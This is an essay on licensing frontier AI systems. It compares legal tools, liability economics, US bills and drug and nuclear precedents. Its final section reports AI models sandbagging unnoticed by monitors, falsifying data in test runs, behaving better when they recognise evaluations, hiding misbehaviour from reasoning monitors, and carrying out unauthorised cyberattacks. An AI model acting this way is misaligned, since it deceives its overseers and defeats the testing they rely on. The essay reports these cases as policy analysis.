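# Licensing frontier AI systems and the grounds for refusing permission to deploy them

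## What a licence does, and why one is proposed for AI

A licence is permission from a public authority without which an activity is unlawful. For example, nobody may drive alone on a public road until a licensing authority has tested and approved them, and someone who drives well without a licence still commits an offence. Proposals to license artificial intelligence would apply the same rule to the most capable AI systems. A company would need an authority's approval before releasing one or, under some proposals, before even training one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a licensing system, uses the term "approval regulation" and takes as its models the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves types of aircraft.

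Several other legal tools resemble a licence. The way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the authority does nothing.

Registration puts a person or thing on a list. A car owner fills in a form and pays a fee, and the registry has no authority to ask whether the owner is a good driver. Notification goes a little further. In England, the organisers of a protest march must give the police written notice but need not wait for consent, and if the police want to stop the march, they must take action themselves. Certification is a statement by a trusted body that a product meets a standard. The Fairtrade mark on coffee is an example, and coffee without the mark is still legal. Liability after harm involves no authority until something goes wrong. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham gives the example of a ladder, whose buyer can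 sue the people who made it if it fails.

Some licences go by other names. The aviation agency "certifies" aircraft types, but a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a type without the certificate, so the certificate is a licence. A licence can also become a notification with a long wait, if the regulator's silence at the end of a deadline counts as consent. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by making firms submit evidence of safety before sale. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA had only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, until amendments in 1962 gave it 180 days and required clinical trials.

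A copyright licence, by contrast, is a private contract by which the owner of software lets someone use or copy it, with no public authority involved.

### What there is to license, and on what grounds to refuse

These proposals usually target the frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines frontier systems as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Because the definition is relative, the category changes every time someone builds a better model and does not correspond to a fixed level of danger.

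Training a model produces its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets other people use the model over a network. Sam Altman (2023), who runs OpenAI, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the company shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft, and that serving everyone else over a network let it watch for misuse and act on it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Deployment means making a model available to people outside the team that built it. Internal use, where a company runs a model for its own work, is separate, and a rule about deployment might not cover it.

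An authority that can refuse a licence needs grounds for doing so, and these can concern the product or the applicant's conduct. A product ground concerns the danger of the system itself. For example, a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including harmful tasks, might find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. A conduct ground concerns the past behaviour of the applicant or the people who run it, such as hiding an accident with an earlier model or breaking the conditions of an earlier permission. Either ground can arise without the other, as when a company with a very bad record applies to release a harmless model.

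### Why act before harm and not after it

The threat of lawsuits already gives companies a reason to be careful, so the case for a licence has to begin with what lawsuits fail to do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) named four considerations that decide between liability and regulation: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what each method costs to administer.

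The reasoning rests on a simple model from *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008). A company spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the total expected cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. If a court makes the company pay *h* whenever an accident happens, the company's own expected cost equals that total, so it chooses the best level of care without a regulator. But suppose the company has assets of only *y*, which is less than *h*, and victims hold it liable only with probability *q*. Its expected cost is then *x* + *q* *p*(*x*)*y*, and it takes too little care.

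Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It saves $1 billion in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a company with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than $20 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $200 million. Because that is less than the $500 million cost, the company doesn't buy it. If victims would win only half the time, the saving drops to $100 million. Shavell's remedy for injurers who often escape liability is to raise damages in proportion, which here would mean a $200 billion judgment. The increase would not change this company's incentive, because it could not pay even the original $100 billion.

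Those figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers due. If due care includes the safeguard, a company that buys it owes nothing, while one that skips it has a 2% chance of losing everything. The safeguard is then worth buying for a company with assets above $25 billion, compared with $50 billion under strict liability (still supposing that every victim sues and wins). But a court has to know what due care was, and Schuett and colleagues assume that many safety practices for frontier AI are still nascent. Negligence also concerns how carefully someone did something, and hardly ever whether they should have done it, or how much; Shavell mentions research and development as an activity that is hard to fit into the standard. A court would therefore ask whether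 a company tested its model properly, while a licensing authority can ask whether the model should be released at all.

How does a frontier developer fare on the four considerations?

Differences in knowledge favour licensing less than its supporters tend to suggest. A developer knows its own model far better than any official does, and in Shavell's analysis this is a reason to let the company choose its own precautions and rely on liability. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. But they assume too that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight. *Certified Safe* argues that officials'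 ignorance is a reason to require approval, since a firm that needs permission has to hand over evidence. That is a fair point, although a duty to report would provide much of the same evidence without a power to refuse.

The developer may not know either, which is a more serious problem. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure, and that learning from real use was vital to safety. If he was right, an authority that prevents a model's release also loses some of the evidence it needs. Licensing release in stages would reduce this problem, and Altman said OpenAI released its models to gradually larger groups.

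Firms' limited ability to pay is a stronger reason for acting beforehand, at least for the worst outcomes. Shavell observes that firms often cause harm well beyond their assets, and an AI-assisted epidemic, one of the dangers *Certified Safe* considers, would exceed any company's means. A high market valuation would help little, because the shares would collapse along with the company's reputation. But a business that can spend over $100 million on training one model, the figure *Certified Safe* gives for 2024, can compensate the victims of a fraud or a data leak. The dispute here is therefore mostly about which harms to expect. Other ways to deal with an injurer who cannot pay include minimum asset requirements, criminal liability, and a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example above, the tax would be $2 billion, which the company could afford. But someone would have to know that the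 probability was 2%, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that reliably for a new frontier model.

Victims may also struggle to sue the developer. There is usually a user between the developer and the victim, and that user may be a criminal in another country. The victim would have to find out that an AI model played a part, identify which one, and show that it caused the loss. A provider that hosts its model may have records that help, but the publisher of an open-weight model generally has no record of what a stranger did with a downloaded copy. The law was also unclear in 2023. When Graham asked whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company, Altman answered that the question was beyond his legal expertise, though he agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. Legislators can clarify who is liable, but they can do little about harm that nobody can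 trace.

Lawsuits appear to have lower administrative costs than licensing, because a regulator examines everyone while courts act only after harm. Shavell (2012) showed in a stylised model that this gives negligence liability a built-in advantage in enforcement costs. Each lawsuit is expensive, however. Estimates he cites in *Liability for Accidents* put the legal and other costs of getting a dollar to a victim at a dollar or more. Frontier AI also has few applicants to examine, because, as *Certified Safe* points out, reaching dangerous capabilities takes large investments, though this holds only while those capabilities stay expensive. Opponents of licensing worry less about examiners' salaries than about delay, and even *Certified Safe* lists regulatory overhead and thresholds that catch safe models among the main difficulties.

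The four considerations make a decent case for some rules that apply before harm, chiefly because some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. They do not by themselves make a case for a licence. A speed limit also applies before harm, but drivers don't need permission for each journey. A licence also prevents the company from acting first and paying a fine later, which matters when the harm is irreversible or the fine would be more than the company owns. The analysis is also compatible with keeping lawsuits. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators make mistakes when they lack information, while some harms never lead to a lawsuit and some companies can't pay for the harm they cause.

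### From the 2023 hearing to the 2026 order

The idea reached a wide political audience on 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. His written testimony asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability, which leaves open whether the authority could refuse anyone. At the hearing he was more definite, proposing an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He said he wanted the scheme for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of that day.

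Graham compared the plan to the licensing of nuclear power plants. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, preferred the FDA as a model and said a developer should have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men that a new agency was needed. She wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and when Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need one. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme that could cover such a vast technology.

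In September the subcommittee's two leaders, Blumenthal and Hawley, published an outline for legislation, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body, according to Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. The senators' example of such a model was GPT-4, which was already on the market, so their threshold was well below the one Altman had in mind. They wanted to combine licensing with legal accountability for harm, as Shavell's model favours. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

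Instead of licensing, President Biden's executive order of late 2023 imposed reporting duties, and only on systems more advanced than any then in existence. The Trump administration concentrated on removing what it saw as regulatory obstacles, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Licensing came back into discussion in 2026 after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, which it described as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested an approach like the FDA's approval of medicines. The executive order that followed on 2 June only asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

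## What needs permission, and at what moment

An AI licence could apply to the company, the training of a model, its release, its use inside the company, or a customer. Road law makes a similar choice by licensing drivers and approving vehicles separately, so a person needs both a licence and a safe car to drive legally. Whoever designs the AI licence also has to choose a trigger, which is the test for whom the rule covers, and a default, which is what happens if the authority never makes a decision.

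### What the permission attaches to

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed requiring every AI company to have a public charter, as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

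A charter can cover everything a company does, including training and internal use, and each renewal lets the authority review the company's conduct. But ten years is a long time in this field. Ten years before Jayapal's proposal, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had not been published. A company that deserved its charter could build something dangerous in the charter's second year, so the framework also requires separate federal approval for each high-risk system before release. The framework doesn't define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast points out, so it is unclear whether a bank that trains a model to detect fraud would need a charter.

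*Certified Safe* would require the first permission before training. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computation would apply for a Training Authorization. It would submit details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and evidence that agreed safety and security measures are in place. The regulator would monitor training, during which it and the company would draw up a list of requirements for release and a set of experiments to test each one. The company would run the experiments after training. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of lawful deployment.

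One reason to require permission before training is that the weights could be stolen before release, and a thief could use them without permission. Another is that new abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. This unpredictability also makes the early decision hard, because the authority has no model to test yet. It can inspect the company's security, but it can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and such forecasts are least reliable in the cases that worry people. A refusal at this stage would therefore be easier to justify by weak security than by predicted danger.

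Most bills in the US Congress apply at release instead. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which defines "deploy" as to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", including by open-source release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has almost the same definition. A lawyer might argue that a hosted model never leaves its developer's custody, but the senators presumably meant to cover hosted services, since they list open-source release as only one way to deploy.

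Release is easy to observe, and by then there is a finished model to examine. But requiring permission only at release misses internal use. A developer could run a new model on its own work for months without deploying it, as the bills define deployment. This matters more as companies give their models more to do. Frontier models now write their developers' own code, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. An AI agent with an internet connection can attack other people's computers from inside the developer's network before the developer releases it.

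*Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment as one of the main challenges for any approval scheme. Few bills deal with it directly. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, does cover internal use. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to restrict a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the developer would not need permission to start using a model internally.

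A rule about release must also define when an altered model counts as a new one. Developers constantly update their models, and other people fine-tune published weights, training them a little further for a new purpose. Romney's bill counts a person who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, while Hawley and Blumenthal's covers anyone who "substantially modifies" one. Either wording could turn a small firm that adapts a very large open-weight model into a regulated frontier developer. Exempting such firms would be worse in one respect, because someone could then buy or download an approved model, train away its safeguards and publish the result without review.

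Rules can also apply to customers. Romney's bill would make sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing record each foreign customer's name, internet address and beneficial owner, and where the customer would use the product. Such records could reveal a training run whose organisers never meant to apply for permission, but not if the customer was American or was a foreign one that already owned enough chips. An authority could also license the users of a finished model, much as governments license people who handle explosives. This could work for a hosted model, whose provider can turn people away, but hardly for one that anyone can download.

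### Triggers and how they fail

The two Senate bills use the same trigger, which is training with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Romney's bill also defines a class of data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a centre would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they don't reach the theoretical maximum.

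Training computation is useful mainly because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model will be. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) recommended it only as a first step in identifying models that deserve attention. They defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities the models could have, because the rules must apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They also warned that better data and new methods can produce leading performance with less computation, and said their own definition was not precise enough for a regulation.

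A fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve and leading developers use more computation. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year is well above the threshold of 10²⁶. Next year a rival can match it with 10²⁶ operations, which is not "greater than" the threshold, and the year after that with a third as much. *Certified Safe* reports that the computation used to train leading models grew more than fourfold a year from 2017. At that rate, a developer using 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold in less than two years, even if its model was by then far behind the best. The rule would therefore cover more and more ordinary models, while it became cheaper to train a dangerous model that escaped it.

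A developer can also stay below the threshold deliberately. Both definitions count only the computation used in training, not what the model uses later to answer a question, even if that makes its answers much better. And some dangerous systems are small. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who asked a narrow drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems out of their definition and thought more targeted laws should deal with them. Romney's bill does include models designed for biology or chemistry, but only above 10²⁶ operations, and a drug-discovery system of that kind probably used far fewer.

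Neither Senate bill lets officials quickly change which systems are covered. Under Romney's bill, the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models can do. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Leaving the decision to elected members makes sense because the definition determines who faces heavy penalties, but it means the threshold could stay wrong for years.

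The need for permission could also depend on a developer's revenue or spending. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill based on a framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework's rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. Auditors can check these figures, and the thresholds exempt universities and start-ups. But they measure the size of the business, so a company with revenue of $400 million and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt even if its model was as capable as any competitor's. A company could also avoid the rules by dividing its revenue and research between affiliates, unless the law added them together.

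Jayapal's $1 billion line determines only who decides whether to grant a charter, because companies below it need one too. Companies still have a strong reason to keep their official valuations below the line, since getting a charter from an agency is likely to be much easier than getting one through Congress. A private company's value is partly a matter of opinion between funding rounds, and a fall in the market could move a company from one procedure to the other without any change in its models. It is also unclear how to value an AI laboratory that belongs to a much larger technology company.

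Measured capability comes closest to what a licensing authority cares about. Senate negotiators working on a separate bill in September 2026 wanted to cover models with the most advanced capabilities, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. If that means the best models at any given time, the test is relative, and a dangerous model would no longer be covered once better ones arrived. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead chose an absolute test for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid systems above a certain level of ability.

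But an absolute level is hard to put into words. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". Under both, the capability to disempower humanity is enough by itself. A model that equals people in many fields but surpasses them in few would meet the first definition and fail the second. Developers would need to know which definition applied, since some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Crowell & Moring describe more specific criteria, such as the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation,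 and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, so a developer might learn only from testing that it had broken a ban on *developing* systems with certain capabilities. Sanders and Casar partly avoid this problem by pausing advanced development until a new agency has rules and a review process. Tests can also miss capabilities, for example if an AI system hides them, which Hawley and Blumenthal include in their definition of "scheming behavior."

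The most workable arrangement is probably to use a computation threshold to determine who must run capability tests, and the test results to determine who may release. Romney's bill comes close to this. Developers whose models exceed its 10²⁶ line have to run an evaluation designed by the government, and the results help an official judge whether they have done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. This doesn't solve the problem of dangerous models below the line, but a harmless model above it should face a test rather than a ban.

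### What happens when the authority does nothing

Under the strictest default, nobody may release a model without approval. *Certified Safe* proposes this, as does Jayapal for high-risk systems. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require federal approval to deploy advanced systems once the pause ended, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The applicant cannot release the model while the authority is undecided or unsure. If the authority is short of staff, safe models are therefore delayed along with dangerous ones.

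Other designs allow release unless the government blocks it. Romney's bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, who *may* review a model after the developer gives notice and *may* then prohibit its deployment. A review could last up to 90 days. Because the office could let a model through by not opening a review, a staff shortage could help a model reach release instead of delaying it. If the Under Secretary prohibited deployment, the developer would receive an explanation, could ask for a second review, and could appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

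The Senate negotiators also favoured a government power to block, with decisions open to challenge by the company in federal court, but they had not agreed how much power the government would hold. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products.

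Anthropic's draft would make blocking much harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and other federal agencies could not suspend it. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Because the government would have to sue first, the model could be in use while the court decided, unless the judge granted an emergency order. If the decision took two months, strangers would have more than enough time to copy any published weights. If the government could instead block first and leave the company to sue, the public would go without the model for those two months.

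The weakest default lets a company release its model once it has filed the required papers or joined the required procedure. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill takes this approach, although the same two senators had called for a licence in 2023. Their bill would forbid anyone to deploy a covered model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handing over, on request, such things as its code, training data and weights. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse permission. The department would report the risks it found to the company, which could then lawfully release the model whatever the test results.

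Officials might still cause considerable delay, because a developer cannot deploy until it has supplied what they asked for. The senators also treated the programme as preparation for something stronger. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. Testing before licensing is sensible if dangerous models are still some years away, but risky if they could arrive sooner.

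| Design | What needs permission | Trigger | Default | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Deployment, and possibly development | Possible dangerous capabilities, with very large training computation as a first proxy | No release without approval, as one option among several | A licensing authority |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Training, then deployment | Planned training computation above a large threshold | No training or release without approval | A regulator that works like the US aviation agency |
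| Romney's bill, 2024 | Release | More than 10²⁶ operations, for general-purpose models and some specialised ones | Release unless the official prohibits it | Under Secretary of Commerce, with appeal to the Secretary |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Release | More than 10²⁶ operations | Release after joining the testing programme | Nobody can refuse; the Energy Department tests |
| Senate draft, as Reuters reported it in September 2026 | Release | The most advanced capabilities | Release unless the government blocks it | The federal government, subject to challenge in court |
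| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026, by Sanders and Casar | Development and deployment | Human-level or greater ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | A permanent ban on superintelligence; no release of other advanced systems without approval | A new federal department |
| Jayapal's charter framework, 2026, as Broadband Breakfast describes it | The company, and each high-risk system | Being an "AI company"; a value of $1 billion changes the decision-maker | No operation without a charter | Congress, or a new authority for smaller companies |
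| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026, as Baker Botts describe it | No prior permission; the government can seek to halt release or use | Very large models, plus revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | Release unless a judge halts it | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

### Where the proposals stand

None of these designs had become law by early December 2026. Romney's bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, two weeks after he introduced it. Hawley and Blumenthal's went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The idea behind it has also spread to a wider bill. According to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, that bill would require developers of advanced systems to join an Energy Department programme of the same name.

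The negotiated Senate draft seemed to have the best chance, because Republican majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz were working on it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. President Trump then suggested that existing powers were adequate. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

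Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in both houses in September, with little hope of passing it in a Republican Congress. Jayapal's framework had not become a bill by the end of November. The Democrats won both houses on 3 November, and any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. On 4 December, however, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas could be included in final legislation, and Trump still opposed anything that might slow the industry.

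## Refusing because the system is too dangerous

A power to refuse a model is of little use until the law states what the authority must find before refusing. American law has long set such standards for medicines and nuclear reactors, and in both fields the authority can refuse an application even if no one has shown that the product is dangerous.

### How drug and nuclear law word the refusal

*Title 21* of the U.S. Code bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application, and it requires officials to refuse the application if any of seven grounds applies. Three concern safety: the applicant's tests were inadequate, the results "show that such drug is unsafe" or "do not show that such drug is safe", or there is too little information to decide whether the drug is safe. The other four concern poor manufacturing, weak evidence that the drug works,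 missing patent information and misleading labels.

Officials therefore need to find actual danger for only half of one ground. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, reproduced on OpenJurist, a federal appeals court said that a drug's sponsor has the burden of demonstrating that the drug is safe and effective. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, and the FDA must refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, according to a Supreme Court judgment on FindLaw. An AI authority probably shouldn't copy this requirement, because people who pay for a useless chatbot usually find out within a week, whereas a useless drug may keep a patient from getting a treatment that works.

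The safety test applies to the use described on a drug's proposed label. A drug can be safe enough to treat cancer but much too toxic to treat headaches. Similarly, if an AI developer applied to offer a model over a network with safeguards, approval would not allow it to publish the model's weights.

The FDA's regulation, eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), expands the grounds for refusal to twenty. Under one of them, the FDA may refuse an application that omits, without explanation, a study the applicant sponsored. A similar rule would be very useful for AI, because a developer could otherwise run a test hundreds of times with slightly different instructions and submit only the runs that went well.

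The burden is lighter for experiments. A company that wants to test a drug on people must send the FDA safety data, but under the U.S. Code it may begin after 30 days unless officials stop it, for example because they find an unreasonable risk to the participants. An AI law could similarly let a developer give a new model to a few hundred vetted testers unless the authority objected, and require proof of safety only before a general release.

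In January 2022, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused an application purely because information was missing. Oklo, a Californian company, had applied to build and operate a small reactor, the Aurora, in Idaho. According to the NRC's refusal letter, *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), staff saw large gaps in the application when it arrived in March 2020. They would usually have waited for Oklo to fill the gaps before accepting it. Instead they devised a two-step review and allowed five months for the basics. They wanted an analysis of the worst accident that could credibly happen, and an explanation of how Oklo had concluded that the reactor needed no safety-grade equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

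NRC staff sent Oklo written questions in September 2020 and found the answers insufficient in November. In December Oklo asked them to pause. It sent two new reports in July 2021, but these described concepts rather than the repeatable methods staff needed. Three public meetings and a round of revisions produced nothing substantive. The NRC then used a rule that lets it deny an application if the applicant does not answer a request for information within 30 days or another set period. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again with a more complete application.

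GAIN's *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022) notes that the regulator had made no safety findings. The Aurora may have been safe, but the NRC understandably would not approve a reactor whose worst accident nobody had properly described. The case is also a warning to supporters of AI licensing, because the review took 22 months and reached no conclusion about safety. Oklo caused much of that delay, but an AI company's model would be badly out of date after 22 months.

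### Why missing proof decides the hard cases

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence shows neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. The authority has to allow such a model if it may refuse only those shown to be unsafe, and has to refuse it if the applicant must show safety. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government, while drug law puts it on the applicant.

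It is usually uncertain how dangerous a frontier model is. The model is new, testers have days or weeks with it, and the disasters that worry people most have never happened. Testing also can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability *f* each time it runs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent test runs without misbehaving is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 0.6% and *n* = 500, this is about 5%. Testers who see 500 clean runs can therefore be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. At that rate, a model that customers ran a million times a day would fail 6,000 times a day. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs, and the runs would have to resemble real use.

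A single bad run can be enough to show that a system is dangerous, but safety is much harder to prove. If the law required certainty that a system was safe, regulators would have to refuse every frontier model. Drug and nuclear law set a lower standard. The NRC looks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, and the FDA accepts evidence from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that a drug is effective.

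A vague standard like this can also be unfair to applicants, because officials can always think of another test. U.S. drug law partly remedies this by letting a company ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of its main trials. Once testing begins, officials can change the agreement only if the company consents or if they identify a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer draw up release requirements together, which could give AI companies similar protection. But two of the five major challenges it identifies are writing a complete list of these requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each.

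### What an applicant can put in the file

A capability evaluation can prove that a model can do something. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body. An attacker with the same 20% chance on each attempt would have an 89% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

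A model's failure on a test of dangerous abilities proves much less than success would, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. The model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released that September, describes experiments in which researchers told Astra to sandbag and its monitors did not notice. High scores can also mislead if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

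The authority would next examine tests of safeguards, in which people or other AI systems use tricks, called jailbreaks, to try to get forbidden help from the model. On one set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has separate software that would catch some of what the model let through. But it shows why an authority should ask how well a safeguard holds up against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI measured this too, and in some tests it used attacking systems that it had kept out of Astra's training, which are a better guide to new attacks than a collection of old ones. No test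 can show that nobody will ever find a way around the safeguards, and the results are little help in judging a stolen copy from which the thief has removed them.

An authority would also want to know what the model does when nobody asks it to cause harm. A model's ability to recognise tests causes the most trouble here. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model oversteps its instructions in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. The testers would see it overstep in only 0.1% of runs and underestimate the problem by a factor of 20. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

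Astra may have behaved well in some safety tests because it suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, put Astra in a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. According to the OpenAI report, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In 41% of samples across Apollo's tests at one setting, and 51% at a higher one, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. These percentages exclude any cases where Astra suspected a test but didn't write it down. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's character in either direction.

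Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise an evaluation by using real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol continue them with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra still showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, but the gap between the models remained after OpenAI removed every task where either model showed such signs. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that kind of work. It is weaker evidence about customers' work, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it covers only what the monitor could detect.

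A safety case has to connect all these results to the use the company wants permission for. For Astra, the argument would run roughly as follows. The model can do great damage, but refusals and filters will stop criminals from using it that way. Its training makes it unlikely to attack anyone unprompted, and monitoring will stop it if it tries. Setting the argument out like this lets an examiner look for the weakest step. If two safeguards each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if they fail independently, and a trick that defeats the first may well defeat the second. Astra's monitoring depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning. A good safety case would have to explain why the monitoring is still adequate, using a method that others could check.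 Oklo's reports described a plausible concept but gave no such method.

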